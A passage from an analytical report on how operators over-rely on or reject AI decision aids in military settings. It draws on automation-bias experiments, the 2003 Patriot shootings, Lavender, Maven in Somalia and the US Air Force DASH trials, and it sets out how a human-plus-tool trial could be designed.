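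One risk of using layers is that operators may not open them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much transparency they wanted, and found them no more accurate than with a fixed setting. The first layer should therefore show the number of independent sources, so that operators see it without having to ask. The tool could also open the second layer automatically when the sources disagree or when it can't establish where a report came from. It should do so sparingly, because a panel that keeps covering the map will soon annoy operators.

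Under the requirement set earlier, the officer must be able to identify every independent source and the age of the newest observation within 10 seconds. The first layer shows the number of sources and the age, and the second shows their names.

### How "94%, three sources" misleads

Suppose C's copy arrives without its link to B's report, and the tool counts it as an observation. The first layer now reads:

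**Armed: 94% · 3 independent sources · seen 20 s ago**

All three items are wrong, and each makes the picture look better than it is. The circle is also too small. Its radius is 310 m, based on 20 seconds of travel, but should be 620 m, so a crew that trusted it would search only a quarter of the correct area.

An officer who carefully checks the second layer is no better off. It lists three platforms from three nations, with "armed" in every row. The times are plausible, and the arithmetic is correct for three independent reports. Having looked for a reason to doubt the figure and found apparent agreement, the officer is likely to become more confident in it. The display meets all three levels of the transparency model, but its explanation is as persuasive as a true one and contains nothing that would reveal the error.

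Better graphics can't fix this, but the display can avoid claiming independence that the tool hasn't established. If C's report has no recorded origin, the first layer should read:

**Armed: 80% · 2 independent sources, 1 of unknown origin · seen 40 s ago**

The second layer can add that the figure would be 94% if C's crew had made its own observation with an equally good, independent sensor. The officer then knows what is missing and can ask C by radio whether its crew has seen the boat. If the tool detects the copy only after showing 94%, it should keep the old figure visible beside the new one and give the reason for the change, because the officer may already have passed the 94% on to the helicopter crew.

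## What is known about operator over-reliance

Operators sometimes over-rely on a tool, following it even when evidence of its mistake is on the screen or one tap away. An officer who reads "94%, 3 independent sources" on a display that is wrong has a different problem, because the officer cannot see the error. Psychologists have studied over-reliance since the 1990s in well-controlled experiments, though under conditions far from combat. There are also wartime cases, but their causes are uncertain.

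### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool misses

An error of commission is following wrong advice. If the tool wrongly labels a fishing boat as armed, an officer makes this error by acting on the label without checking the second layer of the display, which shows that the label rests on one classifier working in haze. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. If an armed boat crosses the video feed and the classifier fails to detect it, an officer who watches only the symbols will miss it.

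Complacency means checking too little. It is a behaviour, so an officer who never opens the second layer can be complacent even on days when the tool makes no errors. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how much checking would be best. If a check takes five seconds and the tool is wrong about one boat in 200, checking every boat takes about 17 minutes for each error found. The checking is worthwhile if an error could lead to a strike, but probably not if it would only send a patrol to look at a fishing boat.

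Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Everyone had the same gauges, which were always right. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the computer about 65% of the time.

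The comparison group makes this strong evidence about the cause. According to *Automation*, a report from the same research programme, the omission errors came from having the aid and not from a general tendency to be complacent. The aid also modestly improved performance on all the events it handled correctly. If an aid raises performance by five percentage points on the events it handles correctly and lowers it by 38 on those it misses, it does more harm than good once it misses about 12% of events. But the students had no flying career or passengers to worry about, and the size of the effect may be quite different in a trained crew.

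Professionals make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that came with no warning. When a false warning indicated an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. The sample was only about 25 pilots, but they were doing their own job in a familiar kind of cockpit. The false memories are a good reason to record what an operator's display showed, since an honest operator may misreport it afterwards.

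Medicine provides a larger sample of professional decisions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 46% among the most experienced. Nation A's officer does a similar task when reading B's blurred, labelled picture of the boat, but has less time and faces an enemy.

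### Workload, attention, past reliability and shared responsibility

The main synthesis of this research is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which explains both complacency and automation bias as results of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators attend to whatever seems to need it most, so they neglect a tool that has worked all day, and each uneventful hour reinforces that choice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them.

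An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows the effects of workload and past reliability separately. Participants without pilot training tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

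A more reliable tool can be safer even when its operator catches a smaller share of its failures. If a tool fails in 10% of cases and its operator catches 82% of the failures, 1.8% of cases are left with an uncaught error. If a tool fails in 1% of cases and its operator catches only 33% of the failures, the figure is 0.7%, even though the second operator would do much worse in any test of vigilance. The danger is that commanders will count on the second operator to catch the remaining errors, when that operator misses about two-thirds of them.

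Parasuraman and Riley write in *Humans and Automation* that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict. An experimental average is therefore a poor guide to how one drone controller will behave in difficult conditions.

Attention also explains why an operator can follow a wrong recommendation despite visible evidence against it. The operator may not look at the evidence, may look and discount it, or may look without taking it in. A Volvo Cars experiment cited in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* illustrates the last two problems. Almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Making sources easier to open helps an operator who hasn't looked, but it does much less for one who has looked and seen what the tool led them to expect.

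*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compared wrong advice with missing advice when automation first failed after a run of correct performance. The first failure matters for a reliable military tool because an operator may use the tool for weeks before seeing one.

Another proposed cause is that people share responsibility with the tool, as they do with colleagues, and put in less effort themselves. In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, adding a second person gave no measurable protection. Two-person crews using the same aid were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid did not flag and to follow its wrong directives. This is consistent with the Minab target, which several reviewers approved from what may have been one database entry.

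The evidence on whether accountability reduces over-reliance is mixed. In Mosier and colleagues' study, telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. Blaming operators afterwards probably does little to make them more vigilant if their job never gave them time to check.

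### Missile retargeting, aircraft identification and chatbots

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied a military task in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Operators had to decide quickly which of several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to divert to a new target. The computer could recommend a missile or leave the choice open. Cummings found that a recommendation discouraged operators from looking for contrary information, which led to mistakes when the computer was wrong. The task was still a simulation, but its time pressure and type of decision were much closer to a drone controller's than those in a student's flight game.

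Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, chose a large sample over realism, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, made a first choice, and could then change it after advice from a human analyst or an AI. The researchers varied how they described the advice and its source, including the amount of testing behind it.

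In the survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short briefing could do harm if it makes operators confident without teaching them how the tool fails. But the participants were members of the public who had a few minutes of practice and faced no consequences, so the survey is better evidence about the attitudes recruits may bring with them than about qualified crews.

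The newest work concerns chatbots. In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own and giving up control of the reasoning. In their three experiments, 1,372 people answered short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to err on some questions. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that users followed the assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and felt more confident in their answers even then.

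Gupta also reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that a user would follow a faulty answer instead of overriding it. If half of users would otherwise have followed the error, tripling the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 would raise that share to 75%. Gupta's opinion piece applies this result to war, which is a large extrapolation. Pilots have practised deciding quickly, whereas most people have never practised these puzzles. On the other hand, the puzzle-solvers could work out the answer for themselves, and a crew often has no independent view of the boat.

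Few published experiments involve serving personnel, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often trained military operators follow wrong advice from a current AI tool. The closest evidence on trained people therefore comes from pilots in the 1990s and from medicine, and the closest evidence on current AI comes from civilians with no training in the task.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

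During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without killing anyone.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified faults at several points before the Tornado crew's survival depended on a person's decision.

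- **Classification.** The battery's computer took the descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.
- **Identification equipment.** The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler backup mode.
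- **Networking.** The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. It reached its headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- **Operators.** The crew had about a minute. The board said that the army trained such crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

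The crew decided to fire on the Tornado. In the F/A-18 shooting, the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile and, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that a battery in automatic mode would then fire. Cohen and colleagues, who misdate the shootings to 2004, describe them as a failure to veto automated engagements, which fits the F/A-18 much better than the Tornado.

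The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report summary. It criticised the identification equipment, the weak links between sensors and how the Army ran the system. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". The board said this approach suits a heavy missile attack. In 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine missiles.

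With those numbers, even a good classifier can be misleading. If it mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the campaign alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had trained mainly against missiles would have no reason to expect that many false alarms.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked for years on the Patriot missile system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had given crews a monitoring job that people do badly, in which long quiet periods are interrupted by a sudden need for judgment, and had not trained them to question the automation. He criticized the Army's training and leadership more than the crews.

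Over-reliance was clearly part of the cause, but it was largely reliance that the Army had taught. It is also hard to say what a more sceptical crew could have checked in the one minute the battery had before it shot down the Tornado, with no reply from the aircraft and no shared air picture. The crew could have waited, but if the target had really been a missile, they would have risked losing the radar and perhaps their lives. Better identification or networking might have saved the Tornado even if the operators' attitude had been the same.

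### Lavender and the Israeli army's reply

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported, citing interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the list had reached as many as 37,000 people early in the war. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the claims that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" and that there was evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer told *+972* that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the usual check was that the person was a man.

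The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria. Much of this reply concerns what to call the software and what the rules required, while the officers described what people did. Both accounts could be accurate, since analysts may have been required to check each target but had too little time to do it.

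The officers said that commanders had authorised the use of Lavender's lists after a check of a few hundred cases found it about 90% accurate. An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds because commanders have accepted a 10% error rate is carrying out a policy, which is not straightforwardly automation bias. Confirming that the target is male, even if done perfectly every time, would also catch almost none of the errors that matter most, in which the software wrongly links a man to an armed group.

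No outside body has published an audit of the lists, the error rate or the time analysts took. The consistent accounts of several officers are meaningful evidence about practice in their units, but they can't show how common the practice was or how analysts who used Lavender compared with those who worked without it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer quoted by Keating, says that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Keating sees the same problem in the Chinese ship report.

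### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published an analysis of early US military AI on 18 November 2026, in partnership with The Intercept. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival of Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia to December 2017, based on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from The Intercept's version.

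| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes with casualties also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes, chance could plausibly explain that difference.

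The largest confounder is a change in the rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took a larger role. The new rules began about nine months before Maven arrived, so they also cover part of the "before" period, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate their effects from Maven's.

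One well-documented case shows how people could misidentify a target without AI. On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter. US Africa Command first said it had killed five terrorists and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019), then acknowledged the two deaths a year later. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes task force members watching live video, logging each "adult male" who entered the truck, and mistaking the woman and child for a single man. The military inquiry called some of the staff inexperienced. Tired or confused people watching video can produce a wrong label that looks precise, as a classifier can.

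The underlying records also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the organisation collecting it changed during the second period. Several forces operate in Somalia, and it is often unclear who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that US strikes appeared to double between 2022 and 2023 probably because other forces' strikes were attributed to the United States. That example is from later years, but the same problem could affect any count of alleged strikes.

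The official count is far lower. Africa Command maintained that its strikes in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, the woman and child killed in 2018. But its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone that alleged at least 18 civilians were killed or wounded. These allegations are not confirmed casualties, but they make it hard to treat the official total as a reliable baseline. In response to the 2026 analysis, Palantir said Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article.

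Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia. The data support this modest claim, which counters advocates' promises of greater precision. But the data don't show that Maven increased harm, and Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept itself calls it nearly impossible to establish AI's role from the available cases. The figures also don't cover what operators did with Maven's output. An increase in strikes could come from over-reliance, but it could equally come from Maven finding more real targets for commanders who wanted them.

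Shabibi describes a strike in Syria in slightly more detail. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, a farm worker named Barakat. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The software appears to have detected the vehicle correctly. If the men were civilians, the mistake was in judging who was inside, and no public evidence shows whether Maven's alert influenced that judgement. A tool that points out something people missed can leave its operators with a decision they have little time or evidence to make.

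Better records would make it possible to answer these questions. In 2024 a US Central Command official said Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such public declaration, and the Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not record its use of AI in individual strikes. If so, even the Pentagon could not compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

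### Rejecting good advice

Operators also ignore tools that would have helped them. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain at a US Army base. In one experiment, the students learned that an automated aid had made about half as many errors as they had, then chose whether to base their reward on the aid's answers or their own. Most chose their own. Some explained that they had seen the aid make an obvious mistake.

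Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's errors more readily than the model's. This suggests that a single memorable failure can lead people to stop using a good tool. However, the participants were civilians predicting matters such as students' success, so the result may not apply to a crew that has trained with a tool for months.

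When armed boats are rare, most alerts from even a fairly accurate sensor can be false, as with the detector of unfamiliar images described earlier. An officer who learns from experience to ignore these alerts is acting sensibly, but will also ignore a correct one. Parasuraman and Riley call neglect of automation "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. A buyer who asks only for a sensor that misses nothing may therefore get one that operators ignore.

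A sceptical operator using a good tool can make worse decisions than the tool would make alone. Suppose a tool chooses between two options and is right 95 times in 100. Its operator overrides half the wrong choices, but also one in ten of the right ones. That leaves 88 correct decisions, seven fewer than without the operator. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem for automated face recognition, which can already outperform the security agents who review its matches. They still see reasons to keep a person in charge, such as legal responsibility and situations that no designer foresaw.

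The public record of war probably understates how often operators ignore valid warnings. A wrongful strike leaves victims and sometimes leads to an inquiry, but people may attribute the loss that follows an ignored warning only to the enemy. An army that reacts to Lavender or Patriot by telling operators to distrust their tools could reduce wrongful strikes but increase the number of valid warnings that operators ignore.

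### How far the findings reach crewed-uncrewed teams

Controlled experiments with students and simulator studies with pilots have firmly established that an imperfect aid can make people miss events and follow wrong advice. There is also good evidence that a heavy workload contributes to these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey would expect complacency in a helicopter crew that flies, talks on the radio and supervises drones. That is still an inference, and none of the figures above is a safe estimate of how often such a crew will become complacent.

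Tests of over-reliance could understate the problem for a crew that receives B's label over a weak link. The students in the flight task could always find the correct information on a gauge, so the researchers could count every failure to look. The crew may have no way to check the label. If it follows a wrong one, a test may record no lapse by the operator, although the outcome is the same. Earlier experiments with several uncrewed vehicles also gave participants the information needed to spot the error, which an ally's drone often won't provide.

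Experiments also lack the fear present in combat, because a laboratory cannot realistically or ethically reproduce the risk of war, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Danger might make a crew double-check a label, or accept the first answer that seems to promise safety. The Patriot crews did the latter, but their orders and training favoured it.

Nobody seems to have measured how a crew divides its trust between its own sensor, its own nation's drone and an ally's. The officer in the boat example may trust A's helicopter crew too much because they are colleagues, and B's classifier too little because it is foreign. A count of how often the officer followed the tool would hide both mistakes because they would partly cancel out.

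## Testing the operator and the tool together

A supplier can truthfully report that its tool is right 90% of the time without knowing whether operators decide better with it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its operational performance. A buyer therefore has to compare operators' decisions with and without the tool, and look separately at cases where the tool was wrong.

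### What the average hides

Suppose that, without the tool, officers are right 75% of the time about whether a boat is armed. With correct advice from the tool they are right 95% of the time, and with wrong advice 45%. If the tool is right in 90% of cases, officers using it are right in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of cases. That is 15 points better than officers alone, but the overall figure does not show that in the 10% of cases where the tool is wrong, its advice cuts their accuracy from 75% to 45%.

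Over 1,000 boats, the tool leads to 180 more correct decisions when it is right and 30 fewer when it is wrong. Whether that is a net benefit depends on what the errors lead to. If the 180 mostly prevent wasted helicopter trips and the 30 are attacks on fishing boats, one of the 30 could easily matter more than six of the 180, in which case the tool would do more harm than good.

The same officers get very different results as the tool's accuracy changes.

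| Tool alone | Officers alone | Officers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |

The last row could describe a month in which fishing crews mount dummy guns. This deception cuts the tool's accuracy to 60%, the officers treat its advice as they did before, and the team does no better than officers with no tool. If accuracy fell below 60%, they would do better without the tool. They might become more sceptical before then, but only if they had some sign that the tool had got worse.

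When the tool is 90% accurate, the team does no better than the tool alone. The officers help only when the tool is less accurate. At 60% accuracy, they correct its mistakes in 15 of every 100 cases. A trial run only in conditions that suit the tool would therefore make the officers look unnecessary.

A buyer who compares tools only on accuracy can also choose the wrong one. Suppose a rival tool is right only 85% of the time, but its display makes errors easier to spot, so officers' accuracy stays at 75% when its advice is wrong. If they still reach 95% when its advice is correct, the team is right 92% of the time, two percentage points more than with the more accurate tool.

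This assumes that unaided officers would be right 75% of the time on the boats the tool gets wrong. But haze that causes the tool to misclassify a boat may also mislead officers. If unaided officers were right only 50% of the time on those boats, the wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by five percentage points, not 30. The trial therefore has to measure unaided officers' accuracy on the same cases.

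### Setting up the trial

American testers are instructed to do this kind of work but have few settled measures for it. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing (DoD, 2024) requires testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the human-machine team and with the rest of the system. The manual does not apply to generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that summarises the reports on the boat. DoD's guidebook for tests during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls testing of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming critical. However, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", so a programme will have to design much of the trial itself.

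The trial should compare the tool with an unaided baseline, meaning the radio, map and message system that officers have now, because that is what they would use without the tool. Half of the officers should start with the tool and half without it. People improve as they get used to a scenario, so if everyone worked unaided first, gains from practice would be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The two halves should also swap sets of boats, so that officers judge every boat both with and without the tool.

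The officers then need the workload and weak connection they usually have at sea. Suppose B's image takes 20 seconds to arrive over that connection. At that rate, an officer with one minute could open at most three images and would have no time left to use them. On an office network, the same images would open immediately, and the trial would record a lot of checking that officers would not have time for at sea.

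With those conditions in place, testers can add faults. The manual requires an independent set of test data that developers have not seen and that allows for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the boat display, the test set should include at least these.

| Planted fault | What happens | What the officer could do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | B's classifier marks a fishing boat as armed | Open B's image | Acting on the label |
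| Omission | An armed boat crosses the video without a symbol | Watch the video as well as the map | Not reporting the boat |
| Copied source | C's copy arrives without its link to B's report | Ask C by radio whether its crew saw the boat | Counting three witnesses |
| Stale data | The symbol keeps moving ten minutes after the last observation | Read the age and ask for a new look | Sending the helicopter straight to the symbol |

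As in the earlier test of counting sources, each fault needs a harmless counterpart, so that an officer who distrusts everything doesn't get full marks. Some faults should be impossible to catch, because some faults in real operations will be too. If the display wrongly shows three independent sources and C doesn't answer the radio, the officer has no way to detect the error. Testers should count the bad decision against the tool and leave it out of the officer's rate of following wrong advice.

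Another group of cases should use the same boats and percentages but leave out the sources, their number and their ages. Without this comparison, the test can't show whether the provenance display helps. If officers follow wrong advice just as often with the display as without it, it isn't helping them catch errors, even if they like it.

Testers should record the separate rates at which officers accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They should also record how long each decision took and what the officer checked before making it, including which layers of the display they opened and whom they called. Decision time is easy to misread without knowing what the officer checked, because an officer who decides in 20 seconds instead of 40 may have understood the display faster or may have stopped looking at B's images.

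### How many wrong answers it takes

The rate at which officers follow wrong advice can come only from cases in which the advice is wrong. Suppose a pilot run suggests a rate of about 30%, and the programme wants to know it to within ten points either way. At the usual 95% level, the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

The answer isn't very sensitive to the guess. At 55%, the rate in the earlier example, it would be about 95.

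A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would produce 81 errors in about 1,600 ordinary cases. At a minute each, those cases would take 27 hours to decide, and the tool would be right about nearly all of the boats, so planting errors is the practical alternative.

Comparing two displays takes more wrong-advice cases than measuring one. With 81 cases for each display, the difference between the rates at which operators accept wrong advice has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The trial could confirm that the provenance display cuts the rate from 55% to 30%, but it would probably miss a cut from 40% to 30%.

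These figures also assume independent cases, but a trusting officer will tend to follow wrong advice again and again, so the tenth case mostly repeats what the first nine showed about that person. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per officer. The correlation ρ is zero if officers differ only by chance and one if each officer always does the same thing. Suppose ρ is 0.2, a figure that a programme would have to measure for itself. Then 81 cases from four officers, about 20 each, are worth only about 17 independent ones, and the margin grows from ten points to 22. With five wrong-advice cases per officer, the trial needs 146 such cases, or 30 officers.

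Finding 30 qualified officers is probably harder than finding the hours. The planted errors should also vary between officers, because if all 30 saw the same five, the result would mostly reflect those five errors.

### Errors that don't look planted

Planting more errors shortens the trial but makes it less like real service. If each of the 30 officers sees 25 boats, five of them wrongly labeled, the decisions take 12.5 hours in total. But the tool is then wrong 20% of the time, and officers will soon stop trusting it. At the true error rate of 5%, each officer would need to see 100 boats to meet five errors, and the trial would take 50 hours. A rate of 10% would take 25 hours and may be an acceptable compromise. Testers can also report results separately for the first error each officer meets, since it most closely resembles a failure after weeks of good service. With 30 first errors, the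 margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

Raw scores from such a trial need correcting for the tool's error rate. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the officers in the earlier example would score 85%. At the tool's normal error rate of 5%, the same behaviour would give them 92.5%. Testers should use the rates they measured to calculate scores at the error rate expected in service, and at a much higher one in case of deception.

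Obvious errors bias the result in the other direction, making the trial overstate how well officers catch ordinary errors. Nobody will follow an "armed" label over empty water, and officers who have caught one absurd error start looking for the next. They can also recognize errors by a pattern, for example if every wrong label comes with a blurred image.

Test errors are best modelled on mistakes that real tools have made. In DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment in July 2025, AI tools proposed weapons for simulated targets, and some of the proposals would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude's example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes such errors as subtle and needing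 more expertise to correct. To catch the infrared error, an operator has to know the weapon and think of the weather, so it is a much better test than a plan to send tanks on an air mission.

### The DASH trials

The Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. They are among the few recent public trials in which serving personnel from several nations used AI decision-support tools. In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management.

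*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a test in which American and Canadian air battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with new software. Average decision time fell seven-fold with the software, and the machines' errors were "on par with human error". Changing the scenarios stopped people from reusing their answers, but everyone seems to have used their existing tools first, so some of the gain may come from practice.

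The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could check. One supplier's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The tools ranked their solutions, so the validity of the top few matters most to an operator, but no figure for those appears to be public.

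Estimates of the speed-up in DASH 2 range from the Air Force's 16-fold to the 400-fold that Breaking Defense calculated from the number of plans per second. Neither estimate includes the time a person would need to find the bad plans.

The best-known numbers come from DASH 3 in September 2025. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on full courses of action, such as moving aircraft to another base. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people working without the tools. Those people took around 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said that the tools took under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. A 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so the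 times are best read as rough.

The gap between 97% and 48% is large, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and allowed one hour for them. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material just beforehand, which people forgot under pressure but the best tools retained. The company whose tool achieved 97% had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

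Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 was one that failed to allow for cloud. Henley reports that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% may therefore be little evidence of whether the tools had overcome that weakness.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, gives their criteria, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. A polished format could easily sway a judge who did know. Having an outside panel score unlabelled plans would have made the comparison much stronger with little extra effort.

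More importantly, the published results for all three experiments omit how often operators accepted a bad plan from the tool or rejected a good one. The 97% describes a tool's output and the 48% describes people working alone, so neither measures how operators perform with the tool. Operators whose own plans failed about half the time might also miss flaws in plans they didn't write, although judging a plan is usually easier than writing one. Testing this with only the tool's natural errors would be slow, since a tool with 3% bad plans would have to produce 2,700 plans to yield 81 bad ones.

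Data on how often operators accept bad plans may exist, since the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing measured operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. But the public accounts of 2026 do not include it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) covers a successor experiment in May, for which Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data from a crew led by a Space Force officer, but not how often the crew accepted bad plans.

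In the May experiment, one tool identified objects, a second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third used those matches to write courses of action. If each tool were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. An operator who sees only the finished plan may not be able to tell that a mistake came from the first tool. A trial of such a chain therefore needs planted errors at every stage.

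The Air Force set up DASH to develop tools quickly, and it seems to have worked well for that. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes developers sitting beside battle managers and improving the software from their comments. This is sensible during development, but it makes for a poor acceptance test because the developers learn what the test contains and the operators get to know the people whose work they are judging.

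### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Henley reports that operators began DASH 3 sceptical and that their trust in AI steadily increased. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that these increased her trust by giving her something to build on. That seems a reasonable response to a useful draft, but it doesn't show whether she or anyone else would have noticed if a plan used the wrong sensor for the weather.

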